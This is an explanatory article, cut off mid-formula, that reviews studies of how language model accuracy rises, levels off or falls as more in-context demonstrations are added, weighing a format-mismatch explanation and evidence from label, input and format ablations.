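# Why more in-context demonstrations can lower a language model's accuracy

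## In-context learning and what overfitting means without training

In-context learning means that a language model performs a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They found that GPT-3 often answered a question better when they placed worked examples above it, and that more examples were "usually but not always better".

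Sometimes accuracy stalls or drops as more examples are added to the prompt, even when every example is correct. This resembles overfitting, although the model has not been trained on these examples. One explanation starts from the fact that a list of input-answer pairs looks unlike the books and web pages the model learned from.

### From next-token prediction to a prompt

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which a model, given "so long and thanks for", might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

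These probabilities come from pretraining. The developers run the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, they look for the weights w that maximise the sum of log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁; w) over all the tokens aᵢ in the text. What the model learns depends on its pretraining distribution, which is the mix of kinds of text it trains on and how often each appears. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues drew about 60% of the training text from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from a second set of web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia.

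A model at this stage is a base model. It continues text, so it may not carry out a request. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that responded to "Translate to French: The small dog" with "The small dog crossed the road." Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. An instruction-tuned model still predicts one token at a time, but this training makes it likely to follow a request with an answer.

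A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. This one sorts film reviews by sentiment:

```
Review: The plot dragged and I left early.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Sentiment: positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: negative

Review: I would happily watch it again.
Sentiment:
```

Each of the first three entries is a demonstration, an input with its answer. One demonstration is one shot, so this is a three-shot prompt. Without the demonstrations, it would be a zero-shot prompt, which usually has an instruction in their place, such as "Is this review positive or negative?" Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fitted into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. In *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) instead count shots per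 answer class, so their 32-shot prompts for a two-class task hold 64 demonstrations.

To get a classification out of a next-token predictor, one compares the probabilities of the allowed answers. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, write the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

Here C is the label space, the set of possible answers. For the film reviews, these are "positive" and "negative". The number of demonstrations k is 3, x₁ is the review about the dragging plot, y₁ is "negative", and x is the new review. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative", with the rest spread over other tokens, the answer is "positive". The zero-shot version of the rule omits the demonstrations and uses P(y | x). Open-ended tasks such as mathematics problems have no short list of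 answers to compare, so the model writes its answer token by token.

In this formula, the model only conditions on the demonstrations. If P were the true probability of each label given the evidence, extra demonstrations could not hurt on average, since an ideal predictor can ignore useless ones. But P is a learned estimate of how text continues, so whether the model makes good use of a tenth or a fiftieth demonstration depends on its training text.

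### A list of pairs and an ordinary document

After "The plot dragged and I left early", an ordinary review would probably continue discussing the same film, perhaps naming the director or the scene that made the reviewer leave. The sample prompt instead gives a one-word verdict and moves to a different film, then does it again. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with biographies, which tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. In a prompt that joins "Albert Einstein was German" to "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the name "Mahatma Gandhi" follows "German", which seldom happens in a biography. The separators between entries can make the prompt even less like ordinary text.

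A Stanford AI Lab post on the same work describes the prompt as a mixture of signal and noise. The relation between each review and its label provides signal about the task, while the transitions between unrelated examples add noise. The film prompt has three of these transitions, and each further demonstration adds one.

The gap between prompts and pretraining text is one of degree, though Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call it "stark" in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*. The web is full of lists, and Jurafsky and Martin note that training text includes plenty of FAQ pages, in which questions and answers alternate much as they do in a prompt. Ordinary prose also repeats templates. Chen and colleagues point to a medical passage in which "mortality rates again in 2015" comes a little before "Infant mortality in 2013". The two phrases are rather like two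 loose examples of one task.

The format mismatch, the difference between a prompt of joined demonstrations and the text in the pretraining distribution, has probably narrowed since GPT-3. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and instruction tuning. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists question-answer pairs and instruction-response prompts among the usual data for this stage. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such mixture, which combines pretraining text with a large new collection of instructions and responses. A recent model may therefore have trained on a great deal of prompt-like text before instruction tuning. But a single question with its answer still differs from a list of fifty unrelated ones, so mid-training may not remove the mismatch.

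### Overfitting as an analogy

In ordinary machine learning, overfitting shows up as error that keeps falling on the training examples while rising on new ones. Suppose someone trains a classifier on 200 labelled reviews, going through them many times. At first the weights come to reflect useful words such as "superb" and "dragged", and both errors fall. Later the weights start to encode coincidences in those particular reviews, such as the fact that all three that mention a Tuesday are negative, so training error keeps falling towards zero while error on new reviews rises.

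Very little of this carries over to a prompt. The weights stay fixed. As Jurafsky and Martin put it, only the context changes, along with the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes from it. There is also no natural training error to measure, because a model asked to classify a review already in the prompt could copy its label. Collecting more labelled reviews is the standard remedy when the classifier overfits, but adding more of them to a prompt is what causes the drop in accuracy here. Brown and colleagues even listed a lower risk of learning "an overly narrow distribution" among the advantages of few-shot prompting over fine-tuning, which is further training on a single task.

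Writers still use the word "overfit" to describe in-context learning. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) wrote that too many examples seem to make a model "overfit to details of the exact examples chosen and generalize poorly". By August 2026, they had removed "seem" from the sentence. Neither version cited an experiment.

Whether overfitting a prompt is more than an analogy depends on what happens inside the network. In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, Sewon Min, the first author of *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, argued that only gradient updates, the weight adjustments of training, can create a new ability, and that a prompt activates existing ones. On that view, a model cannot literally overfit a prompt. The same article describes work on linear regression, a toy problem, in which small transformers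 (the type of network behind most current language models) seem to carry out a standard learning algorithm during a single pass over the prompt. If large models do something similar with film reviews, they could overfit a prompt in a fairly literal sense, in their activations, but results from toy regressions are weak evidence that they do.

A safer term is "overfitting-like behaviour", which means that the model follows the demonstrations so closely that it becomes less accurate on the new question. Two of the three labels in the film prompt are "negative", including the last. A model that labelled the fourth review "negative" because that had been the usual answer so far would be showing overfitting-like behaviour. A model that lost track of a long prompt and produced neither label would also be wrong, but for a different reason, so we can't identify overfitting-like behaviour from a drop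 in accuracy alone.

### Four curves

Plotting accuracy against the number of demonstrations gives a curve, and people who speak of demonstrations "hurting" may have quite different curves in mind.

| Curve | As demonstrations are added, accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | keeps rising | GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions: 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot, 71.2% few-shot (Brown and colleagues) |
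| Plateau | rises, then stays roughly level | Classification and multiple-choice tasks: little change beyond 8 demonstrations (Min and colleagues) |
| Early dip | falls with the first few, then recovers | GPT-3 on LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word: 76.2% zero-shot, 72.5% one-shot, 86.4% few-shot (Brown and colleagues) |
| Late decline | rises to a peak, then falls | Cerebras-GPT-6.7B on MPQA, a two-class opinion task: 71.5%, 83.1% and 79.8% at 8, 16 and 32 shots per class (Zhao and colleagues) |

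The plateau is the least surprising of the four. *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that gains usually shrink as demonstrations are added, and that extra demonstrations help text generation more than classification.

The 3.7-point loss on LAMBADA combines the effect of adding one demonstration with the effect of changing the prompt layout, because Brown and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank layout for the one-shot and few-shot prompts but a different one for zero-shot. They guessed that the models need several examples to recognise the pattern. The late decline on MPQA does not have this problem, but it is small. Zhao and colleagues tested on samples of 256 examples and averaged over five random seeds, so 3.3 points is about eight examples out of 256.

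Studies often test too few demonstration counts to show how accuracy changes as demonstrations are added. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Ministral-3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on the mathematics problems of MATH500. It scored 87.5% with only an instruction to reason step by step and 68.1% with three worked solutions in the prompt. The same procedure raised the accuracy of another small model, Gemma-4-E4B, from 67.7% to 77.9%. Wrong answers in the demonstrations cannot explain Ministral's loss, because the researchers used only solutions that had succeeded. The 19-point loss is large, and it shows that the problem outlasted the models of 2020. But accuracy might have recovered by ten demonstrations, making this an early dip, or it might have peaked at one demonstration and already been falling by three.

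### The mismatch explanation

Each added demonstration gives the model more information about the task, but it also makes the prompt less like the pretraining text, where the model's predictions are most reliable. Accuracy rises as long as the added information helps more than the unfamiliar format hurts, then stalls or falls.

Zhao and colleagues gave nearly this explanation for their own curves and called it speculation. *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?* (2023) suggests something related. On a set of easy school mathematics problems, one good demonstration gave nearly 99% accuracy, and adding a second good one lowered it significantly. The paper suggests this may be because pretraining does not cover inputs that string several demonstrations together, though accuracy near 99% also left little room for improvement. In Xie and colleagues' formal version, enough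 signal per example overcomes this mismatch with pretraining.

Stated this loosely, the explanation fits any result. Two opposing effects of unknown size can make accuracy rise, stay flat or fall, and anyone who has already seen the curve can choose sizes that match it. The fact that demonstrations sometimes fail therefore doesn't test the explanation, which has to account for particular curves.

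This explanation adds little when accuracy rises steadily or levels off. A model could level off after eight demonstrations simply because the ninth contains nothing new. The explanation fits an early dip better, if the harm comes mainly from the switch from ordinary text to a list. The first jump to an unrelated film is unexpected, but by the fifth entry the list has a pattern and another jump is predictable. A late decline is then harder to explain, because the harm would have to keep growing after the pattern is well established, perhaps with the length of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues suppose.

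The format-mismatch explanation also has to account for differences between models. On SST-5, which sorts film-review sentences into five grades, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations per class from one to eight. The accuracy of OPT-13B, an open model from Meta, fell steadily, while GPT-3's kept rising. The task and the number of demonstrations were the same for both. If format mismatch is the cause, something about the two models or their pretraining text must make the same kind of list a worse match for one than for the other. A good version of the explanation would specify that difference before anyone runs the test.

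## How accuracy changes as demonstrations are added

The shape of a curve can depend on where the measurements stop, and the pilot study behind the mismatch explanation already has this problem.

### The 2023 pilot study

Zhao and colleagues tested six models, from the small Cerebras-GPT-2.7B to GPT-4, on five text-classification tasks. Every prompt held equal numbers of demonstrations from each answer class, and they added more until the prompt filled the context window, the longest stretch of text a model can take in. The window was 2,048 tokens for every model except GPT-4. An MPQA demonstration takes about 10 tokens, so 64 per class fitted. An SST-5 demonstration takes about 30 tokens and the task has five classes, so they stopped at 8 per class.

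MPQA is a poor example of late decline, although it was used as one earlier. Cerebras-GPT-6.7B's accuracy fell between 16 and 32 shots per class, but it had also fallen from 75.2% at 4 shots per class to 71.5% at 8, and it reached its highest value, 83.8%, at 64. Accuracy rose overall, and the dips may just be noise, since the standard deviation across five random seeds was 10.3 points at 4 shots per class.

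The SST-5 results are stronger evidence of harm. Cerebras-GPT-6.7B's accuracy fell from 43.6% at one shot per class to 39.5% at two and 38.3% at four. OPT-13B's fell from 48.0% at one to 43.3% at four, while GPT-3's kept rising and reached 48.4% at eight. Both falling curves start at their highest point, and Zhao and colleagues tested no zero-shot prompts, so we can't tell whether these are late declines with a very early peak or early dips that might have recovered if the short context window had fit more demonstrations.

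GPT-4's 8,192-token window left room for more demonstrations, and the effect of adding them varied by task. On CB, which asks whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 89.3% at one shot per class to 83.9% at 4 (12 demonstrations in all) and 82.7% at 16. The standard deviations were between 1 and 2.5 points, so this drop is probably real. On SST-5, accuracy barely changed, at 45.3%, 45.7% and 43.6% with 1, 4 and 32 shots per class. On MPQA, it rose from 67.4% at one shot per class to 90.2% at 256 (512 demonstrations in all).

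### Two opposing effects

Zhao and colleagues supposed that the balance between added information and growing mismatch with the pretraining text differs by task and model, which would explain why some curves rise and others fall, but they measured neither effect. Their data suggest that the number of tokens isn't the main source of harm. The largest SST-5 prompt held 40 demonstrations, or about 1,200 tokens, and the largest MPQA prompt held 128, or about 1,300. At these similar lengths, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B had its lowest accuracy on SST-5 and its highest on MPQA. The conjecture can explain this only if the MPQA demonstrations carry much more information or match the pretraining text more closely, and neither possibility can be checked from the study.

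D²Controller, a procedure for choosing the number of demonstrations, works whatever causes accuracy to fall. It tries each feasible number on a small set of labelled examples and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. This raised accuracy by 4.6% in relative terms over the usual 4 shots per class, averaged across ten models and ten datasets. Ordinary validation on 300 randomly chosen examples did nearly as well for OPT-13B (76.4% against 76.6%) but was one to two points worse for three other models.

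The selected number of shots per class depended somewhat on the prompt format. When Zhao and colleagues replaced "Review" and "Sentiment" with "Input" and "Prediction" in the template for a two-class film-review task, the number dropped from 16 to 4 for the smallest GPT-2 model but stayed at 16 for two larger GPT-2 models.

For five of the six models in that comparison, filling the context window with demonstrations gave higher average accuracy over the ten datasets than using the default number. GPT-3's average rose from 79.1% to 81.4%, and choosing the number separately for each dataset added only another 0.6 points. Accuracy fell on some datasets, but a user who knew nothing about the task would usually have done better with more demonstrations.

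### Code translation and exam questions

Larger context windows let later researchers test many more demonstrations. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) had three of Google's Gemini models translate programs between six programming languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The share of translations that compiled rose from 53.8% with no examples to 61.8% with 25 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and from 57.4% to the same 61.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All three models peaked at 5 or 25 examples and then declined, and by 625 examples some were back near their level with no examples. Each figure is based on 6,000 translations, so a drop of several points is unlikely to be noise, and this late decline is much clearer than anything in the pilot study.

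The paper describes its result as a loss of "functional correctness", a stricter standard than compiling. Across all the models and prompt sizes, 97% of the translations from C# to C++ compiled, but only about 22% passed all their tests. The share that passed fell from its peak for every model, and runtime errors and wrong outputs became more common as the prompts grew.

As Gemini 1.5 Flash received more examples, up to 625, its translations grew closer to the reference solutions in wording and syntax, but fewer of them compiled. This looks like overfitting, since the model may have been copying the look of the examples instead of writing working programs. But Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually got worse on both measures, so overfitting can't fully explain the decline. The 625-example prompts also contained about 555,000 tokens, compared with 22,000 for 25 examples, and a model may handle a prompt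 of that size badly regardless of its format.

*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) compared a few demonstrations with a few hundred on exam-style questions. Each demonstration included a short written rationale as well as the answer. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 86.3% with 8 demonstrations and 82.3% with 400. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score rose from 94.5% to 95.1% with the same demonstrations. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 57.1% with 8 demonstrations and 56.7% with 250.

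Only the MATH500 result looks like a decline. The test had 100 questions, so the loss is about four questions, and Honda and colleagues describe the scores on MATH500 and GPQA as nearly identical. Each curve has only two points, which is too few to show where accuracy peaked.

Honda and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. When they examined its outputs, they found that it broke the required answer format more often with hundreds of demonstrations, and they attribute part of the loss to this. The scoring program counts a correct solution in the wrong format as wrong, so such errors don't show that the model has become worse at mathematics.

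The same paper contains a gain of about the same size. On eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as putting words in order or judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 87.1% with 8 demonstrations to 91.0% with 100 or 150. This overstates the usual benefit, because Honda and colleagues chose these eight tasks after a trial run in which extra demonstrations helped. They explain the contrast by saying that GPT-4.1 can already do mathematics, so a few demonstrations are enough, whereas the puzzles have their own patterns, which a model can learn from examples.

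### Worked solutions

The most detailed recent accuracy curves come from Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*. For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, each demonstration gives a question, a step-by-step solution (a "chain of thought") and the answer. They compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They report that with more demonstrations, classification accuracy improves steadily, accuracy on reasoning tasks is unstable and often falls for ordinary models, and most reasoning models improve.

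The individual curves are less regular than that. This table shows percentage accuracy by number of demonstrations. Geometry and number theory are sets of competition math problems, and DetectiveQA consists of questions about detective novels.

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (ordinary), geometry | 58.4 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 57.4 (at 90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B (ordinary), geometry | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 (at 90) |
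| Qwen3-14B (reasoning), geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (reasoning), DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning), number theory, solutions by Qwen3-14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning), number theory, its own solutions | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |

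Of the two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-14B levelled off and then dipped slightly at the end, by about as much as its accuracy varied between different orderings of the same demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B gained nine points, although its results also varied by several points between orderings. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry seemed to level off and begin falling by 64 demonstrations, but then it jumped eight points, so a test that stopped at 64 would have missed the gain. On DetectiveQA, the same reasoning model lost five points between 16 and 64 demonstrations and then regained only two, while GPT-5.2 improved at every step.

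The clearest late decline is in the second-to-last row. When the demonstrations contained solutions written by the larger Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at 32 demonstrations and had fallen more than eight points by 128. The standard deviation over five orderings was only about two points there. When Qwen3-8B wrote the solutions itself, its accuracy fell less than three points from its peak. Chung and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own output.

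This resembles the mismatch explanation, except that the demonstrations differ from the model's own writing, not directly from its pretraining text, and the difference is in the solutions, since the layout was the same in both cases. The larger model's solutions were the more useful ones at 16 and 32 demonstrations and the less useful ones only at 64 and beyond. If unfamiliar text is the cause, its harm must have grown with the number of demonstrations.

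To test whether the content of the solutions mattered, Chung and colleagues also replaced every worked solution with a copy of the first one, leaving the questions and answers in place. Qwen3-14B's geometry accuracy still rose from 67.0% at 16 demonstrations to 70.6% at 128, compared with 66.2% to 73.1% with the original solutions. So roughly half of the gain did not depend on having the right solution next to each question.

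The order of demonstrations can matter as much as their number. Chung and colleagues developed a method of ordering them so that the subject changes gradually from one to the next. It raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 76.0% to 81.2% at 16 demonstrations, but only from 75.8% to 76.0% at 128. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, the score therefore stayed nearly flat with the original ordering but fell about five points with the better one. They also report that, as they added demonstrations, accuracy usually varied more between random orderings on these reasoning tasks, but less on classification. If a study tests only one ordering, a decline at high demonstration counts could therefore be partly due to an unlucky ordering.

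### Tasks with many labels

The best evidence that more demonstrations keep helping comes from classification tasks with many possible answers. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave five small open models up to about 2,000 randomly chosen demonstrations. Their tasks included Banking-77, which sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, such as "card not working" and "pending card payment", and Clinic-150, which has 151 categories. They tested the models on 250 examples per task and averaged the results over ten random draws of demonstrations.

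Increasing the demonstrations from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of a version of Llama-2-7B with an 80,000-token context window by an average of 36.8 points across five tasks. The largest gain in the study was 50.8 points, and both figures are much larger than any decline described so far.

Part of the reason is that ten demonstrations can show at most ten of Clinic-150's 151 labels, and the prompt didn't list the others, so the hundredth demonstration could still introduce a new label. To see how long the benefit lasted, Bertsch and colleagues recorded when accuracy first reached 95% of its maximum. The same Llama-2 model needed 75 demonstrations on TREC, which sorts questions into 6 types, and 1,000 on Clinic-150.

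Bertsch and colleagues also studied how the model used so many demonstrations. They altered its attention, the mechanism by which one part of a text draws on another, so that each demonstration could draw only on its near neighbours and the start of the prompt, while the new question could still draw on everything. With 500 Banking-77 demonstrations in blocks of 50, accuracy was 77.5%, against 80.0% with normal attention. They concluded that the model mostly looks up relevant demonstrations when it reaches the question, in which case each extra demonstration adds another chance of a close match.

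Accuracy levelled off, with small fluctuations, as demonstrations were added. The reported figures give the best accuracy and the accuracy at the maximum number of demonstrations for 25 combinations of model and classification task. In 13 of the 25, the maximum number gave the best result. In the other 12, the largest drop from the best accuracy was 2.3 points, or about six test questions, for Mistral-7B on TREC.

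Accuracy fell more when Bertsch and colleagues selected demonstrations that shared words with each test question. Llama-2 with its original 4,096-token window peaked at 90.8% on TREC and fell to 85.6% with a full prompt. Their search method added the most relevant demonstrations first, then random ones when it ran out of matches. The later additions were probably less useful and may have diluted the good ones.

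These results come from a limited range of tasks and models, so they may not generalise. Bertsch and colleagues left out tasks on which even a few demonstrations did not help, including TacRED, where accuracy fell between 1 and 10 demonstrations, and Discovery, where it was near zero throughout. They also worked mainly with 7-billion-weight models. They tested two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 with between 50 and 3,000 demonstrations, and accuracy levelled off early. At least some of the gain came from the models learning which labels were allowed.

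### Prompts of a million tokens

More recent models can process far longer lists. In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on prompts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Their in-context learning test gives a model a large block of labelled demonstrations, then a question to classify. Averaged over the full range of lengths, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview scored 98.3% and GPT-5.2 98.0%.

Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview's accuracy did not collapse at a million tokens, the longest prompt length. Those prompts carry about a quarter of the weight in its average, so even if the model had scored 100% at every shorter length, it would have needed at least 93% at a million tokens to reach that average.

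The same models did much worse on other tasks at these lengths. GPT-5.2 averaged 88.2 at retrieving specific facts from a long text with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, but 47.3 with prompts of up to a million. Classification may be easier at these lengths because a long list usually holds several demonstrations similar to the question, and the model needs to find only one of them.

Scores on the in-context learning test varied widely across the 26 models, with a standard deviation of 31.8 points over the full range of prompt lengths. Some of that spread comes from the set-up, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long for a model's context window, which removed many of the demonstrations. The score of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, did not fall when they extended the range to a million tokens. This might mean that it coped with the extra demonstrations,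 or that it never received them. The study reports averages over prompt lengths rather than accuracy at each number of demonstrations, so the results can rule out a collapse for the top models but can't show where their accuracy peaked.

### Where the declines are

| Task | Models | Demonstrations | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, film reviews in five grades (Zhao and colleagues) | Cerebras-GPT-6.7B, OPT-13B | 5 to 40 | Falls from the lowest number tested |
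| CB, three-class inference (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 3 to 48 | Falls from the lowest number tested |
| Code translation (Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues) | Three Gemini models | 0 to 625 | Late decline after 5 to 25 |
| MATH500 (Honda and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 and 400 | Lower at 400, shape unknown |
| Number theory, another model's solutions (Chung and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 128 | Late decline after 32 |
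| Geometry, original ordering (Chung and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | 16 to 128 | Plateau |
| Classification with 50 to 151 labels (Bertsch and colleagues) | Five models of about 7 billion weights | Up to about 2,000 | Steady gain, then plateau |

The declines occur across generations and types of model, including GPT-4, base models such as OPT-13B, Gemini models with million-token windows, and a small reasoning model from 2025. Researchers have also reported them in vision-language models and when the test questions differ from the demonstrations.

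The results divide more clearly by kind of task. Accuracy keeps rising when the demonstrations contain something the model could not have known, such as the names and boundaries of 77 banking categories. It tends to stall or fall when the model already has the skill and must write a long answer, as in mathematics and programming. SST-5 and CB are exceptions because they need only a one-word answer, but they have so few labels that a handful of demonstrations shows them all.

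This pattern is some evidence against the mismatch explanation. A list of 2,000 unrelated messages to a bank is very unlike an ordinary document, yet prompts of this kind produced the largest gains. If the format does lower accuracy there, the extra information more than makes up for it. The mismatch explanation is therefore most plausible for tasks where further demonstrations add little information, because even a small harm from the format would then lower accuracy overall.

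## What models take from demonstrations: inputs, labels and format

How much another demonstration adds depends on what the model takes from it. For example, a labelled film review shows what the inputs look like, which answers are allowed, how inputs and answers are laid out, and which answer goes with this input. A few demonstrations are enough to show a layout and two allowed answers, but the model could need many more to learn an unfamiliar rule for choosing between those answers.

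### Taking demonstrations apart

Min and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these components by altering them one at a time. They tested six language models, ranging in size from 774 million weights to GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The tasks included judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and completing sentences. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations by default.

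The 12 models are six language models, each used in two ways. The direct method, described earlier, picks the answer with the highest probability after the input. The channel method picks the answer that makes the input most probable when the input comes after it. For a film review, it compares the probability of the review's text after "positive" with its probability after "negative".

The table shows the main versions of a demonstration, with examples from a dataset of financial news.

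| Version | Example | What it removes | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price": neutral | Nothing | Baseline |
| Random labels | The same sentence: negative | The link between input and answer | 0 to 5 points below the original |
| Inputs from another corpus | "Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition": neutral | The link and the relevant inputs | Usually 3 to 16 points below random labels |
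| Random English words as labels | The Panostaja sentence: wave | The link and the label space | Below random labels by 5 to 16 points (direct) or 0 to 2 (channel) |
| Inputs only, or labels only | The Panostaja sentence alone, or "neutral" alone | The pairing of inputs with answers | Close to no demonstrations, or worse |

The random-label result made the paper well known. Drawing every label at random breaks the link between input and answer but leaves the rest of the prompt intact. It lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, still kept 97% of its gain from demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations. The researchers concluded that the models had already learned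 in pretraining to associate a positive review with the word "positive", and that the demonstrations mainly prompted them to use this association.

Some losses were larger than the averages suggest. On the financial news dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Some of the small losses may also be uninformative. With the direct method, three of the models did no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could lower their scores only slightly. Later work also found that large models use the link between input and answer.

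The other ablations used GPT-J and MetaICL, a small model described below. Min and colleagues tested the inputs by replacing each one with a sentence of similar length from a news corpus. This lowered scores in three of the four combinations of model and method. On multiple-choice tasks, GPT-J with the direct method did significantly worse with these demonstrations than with none.

Using random English words as labels in the demonstrations hurts the direct method much more than the channel method. A direct model has to produce one of the real answers, so demonstrations that include those answers help it more than they help a channel model, which is given the answer and scores the input.

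Pairing inputs with answers matters a great deal. Channel GPT-J kept 87% of its classification gain from demonstrations when random words replaced the labels but the pairing remained. Without the pairing, demonstrations gave almost no benefit. A list of pairs may differ from the text the model was trained on, but the model needs some such pattern to continue the prompt with an answer. Removing the format to avoid any harm from this mismatch would therefore also remove the benefit.

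### Does more natural text help?

The topic of the inputs matters even though their labels can be random. Min and colleagues suggest this is because familiar inputs bring the task closer to language modelling. A prompt with 16 financial sentences stays on one subject, as an ordinary document would, unlike a prompt that jumps from a lithograph for sale to cannabis marketing and then to a company's revenue.

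This is a form of the mismatch explanation, and it fits the result. The mismatch would be in the prompt's content, since the relevant and irrelevant demonstrations had the same layout. The researchers interpreted the result this way afterward and did not measure how closely either prompt resembled the pretraining text.

Two other results in the paper fit this explanation less well. Unlabeled financial sentences look more like a web page than sentence-label pairs do, yet prompting with them worked no better than an empty prompt. The researchers also compared bare templates with more natural wordings written by people for each task. For a question about causes, the bare template read "Effect: I coughed. Cause: I inhaled smoke." and the natural wording read "I coughed because I inhaled smoke." If accuracy depended mainly on resemblance to ordinary prose, the natural wordings should have produced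 consistently better results, but they did not.

Another variant replaced every input in the demonstrations with the test question and paired each copy with a random label. No inputs could be more relevant, but the scores were significantly worse than with most other kinds of demonstration. Min and colleagues think the repeated text acts as part of the separator and so changes the format. Text that repeats one sentence 16 times is also unlike most pretraining text, so the mismatch explanation can account for this result too, although it did not predict the size of the loss.

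### A model trained on demonstrations

MetaICL offers a more direct test. It is GPT-2 Large trained further on many labelled datasets, laid out as demonstrations followed by a new question. The tests used different datasets, but MetaICL had already been trained on lists of input-answer pairs.

After this training, MetaICL relied less on the link between inputs and answers than the other models did. It should have relied on the link more if an unfamiliar format is what stops a model from learning it. Random labels lowered MetaICL's score by only 0.1 to 0.9 points, compared with up to 5 for the other models. With the direct method, even the choice of inputs hardly mattered, as MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the demonstrations were random news sentences with random labels.

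Min and colleagues suggest that the extra training encouraged the model to rely on what was easiest to use, the format and the list of possible answers. This seems plausible, because if a model can solve most of its training tasks by recognising them, it gains little from learning to use the input-label pairs.

This result weakens the mismatch explanation, because it shows that a familiar format isn't enough to make a model extract more from each demonstration. The mismatch could still be harmful, since the drop in accuracy from random labels measures how much a model relies on correct pairs, and a model could rely on them less while becoming more accurate overall. MetaICL is also very small by current standards, and a larger model might respond differently to the same training.

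### Valid answers and correct answers

Min and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers, so their models could not give an answer outside that set, whereas a chatbot that writes its reply freely can. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the gain from demonstrations comes from preventing answers outside the set.

They tested four instruction-tuned models, including ChatGPT and Llama-2-13B, on nine classification datasets, with and without five demonstrations. They sorted each reply into one of three groups:

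- **Outside the label space:** the reply is not an allowed answer, such as "neutral" when the only options are "positive" and "negative".
- **Wrong form:** the reply means an allowed answer, but the scoring program does not recognise it, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment".
- **Valid:** the program recognises the reply as an allowed answer, which may be right or wrong.

They then followed each question from the zero-shot prompt to the prompt with demonstrations. With N questions, the contribution of the label space is

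$$\frac{n(\text{outside} \to \text{valid and right}) - n(\text{valid and right} \to \text{outside})}{N}$$

The contribution of format has the same form, with "wrong form" in place of "outside". The third part, which they call discrimination, covers questions whose replies were valid both times:

$$\frac{n(\text{wrong} \to \text{right}) - n(\text{right} \to \text{wrong})}{N}$$

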